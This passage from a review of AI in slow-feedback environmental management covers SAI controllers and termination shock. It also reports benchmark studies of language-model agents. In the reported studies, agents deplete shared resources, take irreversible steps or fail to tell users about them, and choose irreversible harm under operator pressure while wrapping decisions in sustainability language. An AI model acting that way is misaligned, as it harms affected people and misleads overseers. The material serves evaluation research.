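Easier questions can be answered sooner. Petchetti and Visioni cite work in which a classifier could tell within about two years which latitude an uncoordinated actor was using. But a farmer in the Sahel would want to know whether SAI caused this year's drought, which is harder to answer than any of these questions. Waxman and colleagues acknowledge that natural swings in regional climate can exceed the effect of SAI for years to decades. So a government could blame the programme for a drought it didn't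 cause, or fail to recognise one that it did.

### What AI has done in climate models

*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) suggested that reinforcement learning could help decide where and when to release aerosols. In *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2019), Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold proposed a set-up with 73 latitude bands, one decision a year and ten-year episodes. They planned to build a fast emulator of a climate model to run it on. Ten years is too short for this problem, because a program scored over that period is not penalized for harm in year eleven, and regional effects may take ten years just to become detectable.

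Quan and colleagues later trained an RL program inside a three-dimensional climate model. Every month it set the amount of aerosol in seven latitude bands, and its reward fell as temperature and the balance of rainfall and evaporation moved away from present-day patterns. It found its best policy after 34 runs of 30 years each. Under that policy, the total deviation was about 20% smaller than under the best constant, uniform layer of aerosol. That is a weak baseline because standard controllers also adjust over time, and the researchers left a comparison with those for future work. The model was also simplified, with a shallow ocean, carbon dioxide that doubled instantly, and aerosols that stayed wherever the program put them.

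The most useful result is that the best starting dose depended on when the program began. When it started before any further warming, it kept the aerosol roughly constant. When it started about five years late and had to reverse warming, it began with roughly 50% more aerosol than it needed in the long run, then tapered off over ten years. The large early dose removed heat stored in the ocean sooner. This is sensible if the model is right, but a cautious operator would start with a small dose and watch for surprises, a conflict that Quan and colleagues also point out. An optimiser whose reward covers only the climate target will favour the large dose, so someone has to add a limit on how fast injections can grow.

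Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, use a climate model that directly calculates how a small change in each control would alter the result, which avoids trial and error. They warmed the simulated ocean by 4°C, then used an optimiser to cool five bands of it, aiming to return land temperatures to normal. The cooling removed 92.3% of the warming over land.

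The choice of goal mattered a great deal. An optimiser set to restore the average land temperature cooled the equator heavily and dried out the tropics. One set to restore the pattern of land temperatures also brought rainfall close to normal, although rainfall was not part of its goal. Adjusting the cooling pattern over time added almost nothing, since a constant version did equally well. The pattern also beat uniform cooling in two AI-based climate models, though by a smaller absolute margin in one of them.

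But this experiment leaves out the slow part of the problem. The optimiser set ocean temperatures directly, with no delay for particles to spread or the ocean to cool. It planned eight days at a time because its calculations became unreliable beyond about two weeks. Real aerosols would hardly change the ocean's temperature in eight days. Dubey and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of an algorithm, not as a deployable plan.

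Emulators, fast approximations of full climate models, are closer to practical use. *A Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for scenario space exploration* (Farley, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses a few fitted equations and runs on a laptop. For a strategy it had not been fitted to, CIDER's global temperature was typically within 0.075°C of the full model's. It underestimated the cooling by 13% in a milder scenario and overestimated it by 8% in a stronger one, and it doesn't simulate changes in the Atlantic's overturning circulation, a possible tipping point. *The Simulator*, a public tool from the research organisation Reflective, converts a start date or target temperature into injection amounts, costs and regional effects. Developers of AI emulators also now have more training data. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) introduced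 the first machine-learning climate dataset to include stratospheric aerosol injection, with 33,739 simulated years from ten climate models.

All these controllers have been tested only in simulations. Harvard researchers planned a small balloon experiment for years, then cancelled it in 2024 without releasing any particles. A start-up called Make Sunsets has released sulphur dioxide from balloons, but in amounts far too small to affect the climate measurably. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo provides better evidence that the particles cool the planet, but it was a single pulse, and decades of steady injection could have different effects.

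### Termination shock

If injections stop suddenly, the warming they were hiding arrives within years. Researchers call this termination shock. Suppose SAI is hiding 1°C when it stops. Using the one-year particle decay and the 5.7-year ocean response from above, the warming that has returned after $t$ years is roughly

$$1 - \frac{5.7\,e^{-t/5.7} - e^{-t}}{4.7} \text{ degrees.}$$

If aerosol injection stopped, about half of the warming it had masked would return within five years and nearly 80% within ten. The world would warm by up to 0.12°C a year, more than four times the recent rate. Exchange with the deep ocean would slow the later warming, but species and farmers would still have much less time to adapt than under ordinary warming.

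Waxman and colleagues want any system to allow a gradual phase-down over "years to a decade" to avoid this. A decade may not be enough, because in the same rough calculation a steady ten-year phase-down lowers the fastest warming only to about 0.08°C a year. Lowering it to 0.03°C a year takes a phase-down of about thirty years. The shock is smaller if SAI is offsetting less warming, or if people have removed carbon dioxide from the air in the meantime.

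Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is easy to reverse in its first years, since an operator can ground the aircraft on any day. But each further year of greenhouse gas emissions adds to the warming that the aerosols mask. Eventually no government may be willing to accept the consequences of stopping, and the intervention would then be irreversible in the sense used for the cod collapse.

This could happen before evidence about regional effects is available. The strategies that Petchetti and Visioni studied cool the world by half a degree over the first ten years while greenhouse gases keep warming it. By the time the classifier could tell the strategies apart, SAI would be masking more than 0.7°C of warming. A weaker programme would create a smaller commitment, but its effects would be harder to detect. In tests of one strategy at several strengths, the classifier recognised the strongest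 version well and the weakest poorly.

Operators can quickly correct harm that comes from where they inject the aerosols, but they have to know which injection pattern would be better. They can move the injections to other latitudes while keeping the total cooling the same, and most of the old particles will be gone in a year or two.

Having several operators could also soften the effects of a sudden stop. Farley and colleagues simulated three actors with different goals, one of whom quits in 2053. The jump in temperature is limited because the second actor is still injecting and the third, which had phased out its injections but kept half its capacity ready, restarts after a year. The two then need until 2065 to establish a balanced joint programme. The scenario isn't a forecast, and a war or financial crisis that stopped one operator might stop the others too.

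### Research or prohibition

Supporters of research say that emissions are falling too slowly and that SAI may be the only way to limit warming in the coming decades. Governments might then use it in an emergency, which would be safer if scientists had already tested the particles and built the instruments to monitor them. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) argues that engineered particles can help build the measurement tools any decision would need. Kushnir and Waxman both worked on the proposal from Stardust, a company developing an SAI system, so they have a commercial interest in this argument.

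Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out what staged research might involve:

| Phase | Time | Cost | Expected cut in uncertainty about cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study existing evidence | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | – |
| Small outdoor experiments on particles | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | About 25% |
| Test how particles spread around the globe | 4–11 years | $270 million–1.14 billion | About 66% |
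| Begin cooling and monitor it | Ongoing | Not yet known | – |

The first three phases would take 10 to 22 years if they ran one after another. The uncertainty estimates concern how well the particles cool, not who would lose rain. Waxman and colleagues accept that small experiments cannot reveal the climate effects of a global programme. The last step would therefore be taken without experimental evidence of those effects, even if every earlier step had gone well.

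Supporters of prohibition cite political as well as physical risks. In 2022 Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an international non-use agreement in which governments would refuse to deploy solar geoengineering, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments or grant patents for it. They argue that its effects on weather, farming and water can never be fully understood in advance, that hope of a technical fix weakens the pressure to cut emissions, and that no existing institution could govern its use fairly, especially for poorer countries. Their agreement would still allow ordinary climate research. In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), the climate scientist Jessica Wan says the worry about emission cuts helped keep the subject taboo for a long time.

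Termination shock strengthens the objection about institutions, since a programme might have to continue for many decades through wars, elections and changes of alliance. The strongest reply is that a government might break a ban during a crisis. It would then be starting late, which is when Quan and colleagues' program selected the largest opening dose. Computer modelling and better monitoring of the stratosphere are useful with or without a ban. Outdoor development is harder to justify until governments have agreed who could stop it.

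Governments are divided over such interventions. Mexico announced a ban in 2023, Tennessee and Florida have passed bans, and African environment ministers have called for a non-use agreement. The European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment in 2024 but supported responsible research. Britain's research agency ARIA committed about £57 million in 2025 to studying ways to cool the climate, including small outdoor experiments, though the British government said it did not favour deployment. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, countries could not agree even to set up an expert group.

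Stardust raised $60 million in 2025, and *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, 2026) describes a marked increase in activity and private investment. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) argues that states and companies increasingly treat the technology as a source of strategic advantage, and that governance is lagging behind. However, *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) finds that a rogue actor is unlikely to take control of the global temperature. A coalition large enough to run SAI for decades could still disagree about the target temperature, which the controller needs before it can calculate anything.

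## How language models handle slow feedback and irreversible steps

A language-model agent is a large language model that takes actions through tools over many steps. An agency could use one to read survey reports, run a stock model, draft a quota and publish it, without first training anything in a simulator. The agency would want to know whether the agent detects slow damage and whether it stops before an irreversible step.

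Tests of how language models handle slow feedback and irreversible steps have so far not used real ecosystems. The best evidence on delayed effects comes from a simulated grocery business. Tests of shared resources use an imaginary lake or battery, and tests of irreversible steps mostly use office tasks such as cancelling flights. Other tests use questions about the environment, but they end when the model answers, before any delayed effects could appear.

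### Seeing a delayed effect without acting on it

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) uses a test called SMB Bench to put 16 models in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler. The test lasts 90 days. Each morning the model starts a fresh conversation with only the business records and its own notes. It orders stock and decides whether to protect its six restaurant and catering customers from shortfalls by buying emergency supplies at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

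Two delayed effects make this hard. Shoppers who find an empty shelf never appear in the sales records, so demand looks lower than it is. Weeks after receiving short deliveries, customers also order less. Three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short can reduce a customer's orders by two-thirds.

The researchers compared the models with a fixed buying rule that uses no notes and orders enough stock to cover expected sales until the next delivery plus a day and a half. The rule earned an average of $6,412 a quarter. Only Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra averaged more, at $7,275 to $7,749, and none of the three beat the rule reliably. A script based on expert buyers' methods earned $10,795.

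Models often identified a problem in writing but did not change what they did. Bansal and colleagues examined nine models in detail. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that forecast. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had sold out seven days in a row but kept ordering too little, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

The same thing happened with lost customers. In 323 quarters, customers reacted to short deliveries by ordering less. Models linked the falling orders to their own shortfalls in 69 of those quarters (21.4%). They made the link and protected all six customers within three days in only 12 of the 323 (3.7%). Grok 4.7 made the link in 26 runs but never acted on it that quickly.

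The 3.7% leaves out protection that a model switched on in the first two days, so it is not a success rate. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had protected every customer and GPT-6 Astra had protected about 94% of their product lines, so neither had much left to change. A better test of learning compares these quarters with quarters at the same businesses in which customers never reacted. From day 14 on, models increased protection by only 1.5 percentage points more when customers were leaving, and no single model showed a clear difference. Models seem to have protected customers more reliably by starting cautiously than by learning from losses.

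In one run, Gemini 4 Argon did learn the way an adaptive manager would want. It protected two customers on day 2 and left four exposed. On day 10 it compared the groups, found that the exposed customers' orders had roughly halved, and protected those four too that morning.

A fishery offers few chances to compare results and change course. The wholesaler had six customers to compare and 90 mornings on which to change course, while northern cod is one stock with one quota a year and feedback delayed by about five years. But some of the failures to follow through may come from the daily routine, in which each conversation starts from scratch. An agent that advises on a yearly quota could spend weeks on the records, and scientists would read its notes.

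### Training a model to follow through

Bansal and colleagues then tried to train a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to make better decisions, after two simpler approaches had failed. Rewarding good daily restocking had raised the daily scores but lowered profit over the quarter, much as counting burned acres made fire suppression look like a success. They had also trained a related model to imitate 65,235 recorded actions from profitable runs, but it broke down in 17 of 24 trials and never beat the run it was continuing.

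Practice worked better when the model started partway through a quarter. The program restored a recorded business to a morning between day 60 and day 85, and the model finished the quarter four times. The model earned a reward for each attempt that made more profit than the original run. All four attempts had the same starting position and the same random events, so the differences between them came from the model's choices.

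The researchers tested the model over 12 quarters on a business it had never seen, giving the trained and untrained versions the same written instructions.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Times per quarter that the model withdrew protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 25% | 8% |
| Average result per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

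The model followed through more consistently but hardly got better at diagnosis. Severe losses fell from three quarters to one, which could easily be luck. The average gain was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the true gain could be zero.

To protect customers, the trained model had to keep making emergency purchases, because it kept less than a day's stock while its suppliers took 1.3 days on average to deliver. These purchases cost $11,868 a quarter, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, and in five of the 12 quarters the trained model ran short of cash for them. A conservation agent could make a similar mistake by carrying out every emergency rescue while neglecting the routine work that prevents emergencies.

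### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of how language models manage shared resources. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit. The agents can catch a total of 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, which gives each of them 120 tonnes over a year. With seven Llama and Mistral models, the agents emptied the lake in the first month and got 20 tonnes each. No model sustained the resource in every run across the lake and two similar settings, a pasture and a pollution problem.

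Those models are now very old. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for the full 12 months. The first catch largely decided the outcome. Groups that began by taking less than half the fish lasted the year, while groups that took more than 70% usually ran out within two months. Taking 70 of the initial 100 tonnes leaves 30, which grow to 60, so a second catch of 70 is impossible.

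Results depend on the prompt as well as the model. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang et al., 2026) compared two ways of telling agents to reason when they can't communicate. In GovSim, agents that tried to predict one another's moves caught a total of 207, while agents that worked out a fair division from the shared situation and their own role caught 400. A GovSim score therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt, and an agency that changes the prompt needs a new score.

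The original lake is also too easy a test of how agents handle slow decline, because damage shows within a month. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) made it harder by shrinking the lake over 12 rounds. In half of the runs, the agents could also write laws, such as catch limits, and vote on them. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, out of 40 runs in each case.

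| The lake's capacity | No laws | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 | 0% | 2.5% |

The middle row is the most relevant to a slow environmental change. The lake could just about feed everyone over the whole game if the agents saved enough fish in the good early rounds. Almost no group managed it, with or without laws. The improvement in the top row could be chance once the experiment's six comparisons are taken together. Rehm used eight models, several of them small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, so stronger models might plan further ahead.

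In the worst case, the lake could not feed all five agents. They often drafted laws to remove a member, then voted against those laws. In a controlled test, the same law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named an agent who would have to leave at once, but 55% when the removal would happen in a later crisis. If human fishers vote in a similar way, managers may find it easier to agree on a trigger for closing a fishery years before it would close anyone's harbour. Starting the group with a reserve of 100 units raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because the agents shared it.

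### Acting as if the future hardly counts

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four AI agents draw electricity from a shared reserve. Like a fish stock, the reserve refills fastest when it is partly full. Each agent's instructions are to keep its own power on. The agents can't talk to one another, but they can cut their own demand. Each run used four copies of one model: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

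All three models kept the reserve healthy as long as demand stayed within its fastest refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents hardly held back, requesting on average 21% more than the reserve could replace. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest, which left the agents with less power in later rounds.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. The researchers calculated that purely selfish planners would sustain the reserve if each round counted for 95% as much as the one before. The models behaved more like planners with a lower discount factor, who give future rounds less weight. Nobody had set a discount factor for the models, so an agency can't find it in the agent's instructions and has to infer it from the agent's behavior.

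Comparisons with people are scarce and dated. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a game about picking apples from six trees. Apples regrow, but picking a tree's last apple removes the tree for good. A greedy program picked constantly, and random shocks removed more apples. The human groups left more apples and trees. The researchers think people left the last apples alone while the agents tended to take them. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, but still not as well as the people. GPT-4 is several generations old and worked from written descriptions of the game, so the gap may have closed since.

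### When every user has an agent

Real resources often have several managers. Provinces, fishing companies and conservation groups might each send an agent to negotiate over one river. In 77 office scenarios, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. The table gives Claude Opus 5's results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

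| Task | One agent for everyone | One agent each, able to send messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic | 85% | 70% |
| Merging software fixes before a deadline | 92% | 81% |

The clinic figures cover cases where facts about a patient arrived over several calls. When the Opus 5 team failed to book a patient in time, the cause was usually not missing information, since in 80% of these cases some agent had all the facts by the end. In the budget task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen.

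Agents can underuse a shared resource as well as exhaust it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents choose between two services that can together complete eight jobs. In all five models, agents that read the same record tended to leave capacity unused. Giving each agent in a group a different random number reduced the unused capacity.

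Simple instructions fixed much of the clinic problem. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5's success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. But the clinic had an obvious right answer that someone could write down, whereas provinces that disagree about how much water to leave in a river would first have to agree on the instructions.

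### Stopping before an irreversible step

An agent that refuses everything is safe but useless, so a fair test has to check that it acts when it should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should do the job in one and refuse or ask a question in the other. In a hypothetical pair for a dam operator, both tasks ask the agent to release a flood under an approved permit. All the records agree in the first task, but in the second the permit register gives a different date from the operator's file.

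An agent earns credit only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%. Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. A model's performance on ordinary tasks did little to predict whether it stopped when it should.

Some agents took the irreversible step before refusing the task. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and book a later one might cancel, discover that no later seat was available, and then report the problem. Queensland's sugar bureau made a similar mistake when it released cane toads without checking whether they ate the beetles. About half of the pairs require only a report or an analysis, so the overall score doesn't measure how often agents make irreversible mistakes. The models also date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

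Newer models do much better in one narrower test. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking an agent to do something irreversible to one record, such as cancelling a named person's flight, when two records match. The researchers varied how much the search revealed. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search shows | Earlier agents that act anyway | Newest models that act anyway |
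|---|---|---|
| Both bookings | 20% | 0% |
| One booking and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One booking and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One booking, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

The newest models always opened the second booking when the search results included it in their count, and they never cancelled the wrong one. When nothing hinted at a second booking, they acted almost every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better in that situation without asking first, because if everything an agent can look up is the same whether there is one booking or two, it must act equally often in both cases.

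The same logic applies to a hidden tipping point, which surveys of a healthy stock may not reveal. An agent that reads only those surveys can't fish more carefully where there is a tipping point than where there isn't. It can be cautious in both cases, or ask for evidence that would distinguish them. The newest models' good record with visible warnings is therefore weak evidence that they would protect a fishery whose surveys give no warning.

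The position of a warning also affects how often models act. A note beside the search result cut the newest models' rate of acting to 3–14%, but the rate was still 38–81% when the same limit appeared in the search tool's description. The note also stopped them from acting in most cases where only one booking existed. That much caution is reasonable for a flight cancellation, but it could be very harmful in an emergency rescue, where waiting can be the irreversible choice.

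Making the action reversible did not solve the problem either. When 13 earlier agents could undo it, those that had held back became more willing to act. But most of the agents that acted after seeing a count of two told the user about the second booking no more than half the time, and users can't ask an agent to undo a mistake they don't know about.

### When looking changes what is possible

Managers sometimes damage a system by investigating it, as when they fish a stock down to find out where it collapses. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) uses 60 small time-travel puzzles to test whether models notice this kind of harm. The agent can read records and then go back to change one event, but it can't change anything it has read about, so reading the wrong record can remove the option it needs.

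In puzzles where the agent should leave a record unread, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read it 56% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 39%, Claude Haiku 5.5 28% and DeepSeek Flash only 4%. The mistake lowered Sonnet's success rate to 67%, compared with 91% for the best possible strategy. Sonnet, Luna and Haiku did not apply the rule in time, but they evidently could work out what it implied, because after reading the record they usually gave up on the blocked change or stated that it would fail.

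A one-sentence reminder in the rules removed between a third and a half of these mistakes. Repeating it beside every record cut the mistake rates to 1% for Sonnet, 6% for Luna and 3% for Haiku, and the models still read the records they needed. An agency could try this by attaching a warning to each proposed experiment that might push a population too low. Nobody knows yet whether this would help in ecology, where it is often unclear which experiments are dangerous, whereas a careful reader of the puzzles could work out the danger from the text.

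### Calculations and attitudes

The best models can now do most textbook environmental calculations. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 problems in atmospheric science that they had to solve by writing and running code. Scores ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning. On a smaller set of 131 problems from hydrology, ecology and other fields, the five models tested ranked in the same order.

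Even strong models often used the usual method on problems where some condition made it invalid. This matters more in management than you would expect from the high scores. A standard harvest formula gives sensible quotas for many stocks but a disastrous quota for a stock with a tipping point, and it is equally easy to calculate in both cases.

Advice also depends on values. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) gave 31 models questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes. Nineteen scored higher than the average German both on concern for the environment and on beliefs about protecting it. In a further test of three models, answers changed when users described themselves, for example as a chief financial officer or an employee of an environmental group. Across two scales from 0 to 10, the combined shift was about 0.7 points for GPT-5.2, 1.6 for Grok 4.1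 and 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This study measured changes in survey answers and did not test whether a model's recommended catch would also change with the user's identity. If it did, a fishing company and a conservation group could each consult the same model about northern cod and become more certain that the other side was wrong. Agencies can reduce this risk by leaving the user's identity out of the question, or by asking it again under several identities and comparing the answers.

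The models were even less reliable at estimating the monetary value of nature. Their answers about how much to spend on preserving ecosystems could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question asked for billions or trillions. A program that optimises a policy will treat any figure it receives as exact, so people should check a language model's value for a species or a forest before using it.

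### Harmful choices under pressure

Models rarely recommend obvious environmental harm in ordinary use. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a category for harmful environmental decisions, such as restoration plans designed around a short-term target. When no one tried to trick the models, 19 of 22 gave no harmful answers, and the other three gave harmful answers 5–10% of the time. The scores move in steps of 5%, which suggests about 20 questions per category, and even a perfect score on 20 questions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Another language model marked the answers, and it might miss a plan whose harm takes decades to appear.

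In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) tested whether models still give good answers under pressure. They wrote scenarios in which one option brings a near-term gain but does irreversible harm and another benefits everyone, then added increasingly forceful instructions. The table shows how often Qwen3-30B, an open model released in 2025, chose the harmful option in 22 scenarios.

| Pressure on the model | Chose irreversible harm |
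|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A performance target | 0% |
| One measure is all that counts | 9% |
| A threat to decommission the model | 14% |
| An instruction to ignore side effects | 64% |
| Maximum pressure | 77% |

The big jump came when the model was told to ignore side effects. This shows that an operator can remove the model's caution with a sentence. It doesn't show that the model secretly prefers profit to nature, since the model was partly just following instructions.

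Northen and Wang also tested 21 models that companies offer to the public. The models' average rates of harmful choices across the levels of pressure ranged from 0%, for two leading models, to 93%. These figures come from single runs of scenarios that the researchers keep private. An AI system wrote the scenarios under their direction, and Claude models helped with the work. The researchers acknowledge that this may have favoured the Claude models, which were among the best performers. Small technical changes can also affect results; updating the software that runs Qwen3-30B lowered its average rate of harmful choices from 25% to 20%.

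Extra training on documents about projects that benefit both people and nature reduced Qwen3-30B's harmful choices under maximum pressure from 77% to 5%. The trained models still went ahead in all 16 scenarios where acting was right, such as controlling crop pests. Heavier training reduced the rate only to 32%. The difference between the versions is uncertain because the test used 22 scenarios with one run each.

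The operator's instructions had an even larger effect on the untrained model. Northen and Wang told it to open each answer with warm words about sustainability but base its decisions on near-term business results. It then chose irreversible harm in 91% of scenarios with no other pressure. An agency that checks only the wording of such a model's advice would miss the problem.

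## Training caution without training inaction

It can take decades to learn whether a decision about a fishery or forest was good, but developers train a model in weeks or months. They therefore have to train it on faster feedback, such as simulator results, early measurements or people's ratings. Each of these can reward bad decisions, but guarding against that too strongly can produce a system that never acts, even when a species is already disappearing.

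### Early measurements and human ratings

In a hypothetical example, an agency wants software to plan the replanting of a hillside so that a forest stands there in 30 years. If the software earns a point for every seedling planted, it will plan for as many as the budget allows, even where they will die.

Counting the survivors after three years is better, but it can still favour the wrong plan. Suppose 90% of the fast-growing seedlings are alive after three years but only 20% after 30, because their shallow roots fail in the first severe drought. Of the slower-growing trees with deep roots, 70% are alive after three years and 50% after 30. Software trained on the three-year count will choose the fast-growing trees.

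Luck can mislead the software too. Suppose it compares 100 plans, and half the variation in their early scores comes from quality and half from chance. On average, only half of the winning plan's lead over a typical plan will be real. Comparing more plans makes the overestimate larger, because a very lucky score becomes more likely. Foresters can check an early measure against old plantings. If the plots that scored best on it after three years also did best after 30, the measure is useful, at least while the climate stays similar.

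A simulator can show year 30 within seconds, but if its builders left out severe drought, shallow-rooted trees will still do well in the simulation.

In 2024 Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined ratings that developers use to train language models and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. A model trained on such ratings may learn to tell a forester that oaks will thrive when the evidence shows only that they probably will.

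An agency can score probabilities instead. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An adviser who believes an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.36 for saying 95%, so exaggerating raises the expected penalty. The score can't be calculated until the result is known, so it can improve forecasts of next year's survey but does little for forecasts of the forest's condition in 30 years.

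### Working out which decision mattered

Even if a simulated run lasts 30 years, the program still faces the credit assignment problem of working out which of its decisions caused the result.

Suppose one quota lowers the total catch over the next 20 years by 1 unit compared with an alternative, while chance makes each year's catch vary by about 5 units. The 20-year total then varies by about 22 units. To estimate the quota's effect with a standard error of half a unit, the program needs about 4,000 runs with each quota. It can avoid most of these runs by simulating the two quotas in pairs, with the same saved starting state and the same random weather in both runs of a pair. If the paired totals have a correlation of 0.99, about 40 pairs are enough.

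Bansal and colleagues used saved states from their grocery simulation to check whether models' own notes contained good advice. After weeks with many empty shelves, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 50 notes recommending more stock, but they seldom acted on them. When the researchers replayed the episodes with the recommended orders, the quarter's result improved by 1.3–2.7% of sales. The method requires rerunning past events, which nobody can do with a real cod stock.

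Historical records are a poor substitute when effects are slow. If managers had chosen between a high and a low quota by tossing a coin every year, a new policy that specifies one of the two quotas each year would match only about one 20-year record in a million. Statistical methods can use partial matches, but they need more data or stronger assumptions. Chapman and colleagues describe judging untried policies from old data as a key challenge for environmental work. They note that medical researchers have developed many techniques for it, but hospitals have far more cases to learn from.

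Early rewards can speed up training without changing which policy is best, if the program later loses them. In the replanting simulation, it could gain a point for each live seedling and lose it when the tree dies or the run ends. Without discounting, these points add up to zero, so only the reward for the forest at year 30 affects the final total. The program can still use the points during training to judge its progress. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this result in 1999. Training still needs a simulator that reaches year 30, since a run that stops at year three has no final reward to learn from.

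### Penalties for side effects

Nobody can write a reward that covers everything an intervention might damage, so researchers have tried a general penalty for actions that close off future options. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a penalty based on how easily a program can reach other situations after an action, compared with how easily it could have reached them if it had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss across all situations.

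Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals instead of situations. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the program a set of extra goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them. The goals can be random, because breaking something tends to interfere with many goals at once. In the form that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used, the program's score for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

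$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, $Q_i$ is the highest total reward the program could still earn on extra goal $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

In a hypothetical example, a program earns points for pumping water from a pond to a farm. The three extra goals are to keep the pond's rare frogs, supply the farm in later years, and keep the reeds.

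| Action | Reward | Frogs | Later supply | Reeds | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Pump lightly | 3 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Pump heavily | 5 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

With no penalty, the program pumps heavily. With $\lambda = 2$, heavy pumping scores 5 − 8 = −3 and light pumping scores about 1.7, so the program pumps lightly, even though the reward has no term for frogs. If $\lambda$ is above 4.5, it does nothing.

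Light pumping scores best only when $\lambda$ is between 0.6 and 4.5, and a real designer wouldn't know those limits. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn about the common practice of starting with a strong penalty and lowering it until the program does something useful. A designer who tried $\lambda$ values of 10, then 5, then 0 would go straight from inaction to heavy pumping.

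The original tests used tiny worlds made of squares. In one, the shortest route to a goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Both routes make the exact starting position unreachable, so a penalty based only on whether that position could be reached again did not favour the longer route. The relative reachability penalty did, because pushing the box into the corner makes more positions unreachable. Turner and colleagues used five worlds in 2019. Attainable utility preservation got the best result in all of them, relative reachability in three, and a program with no penalty in two.

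The 2020 tests used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The game is still far from an ecosystem, but damage in it can spread over time. In a task where new cells appeared at random, the penalised program earned 111% of the ordinary program's reward with 39% of its side effects. In another task, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. When Turner and colleagues raised the penalty far enough, the program stopped moving.

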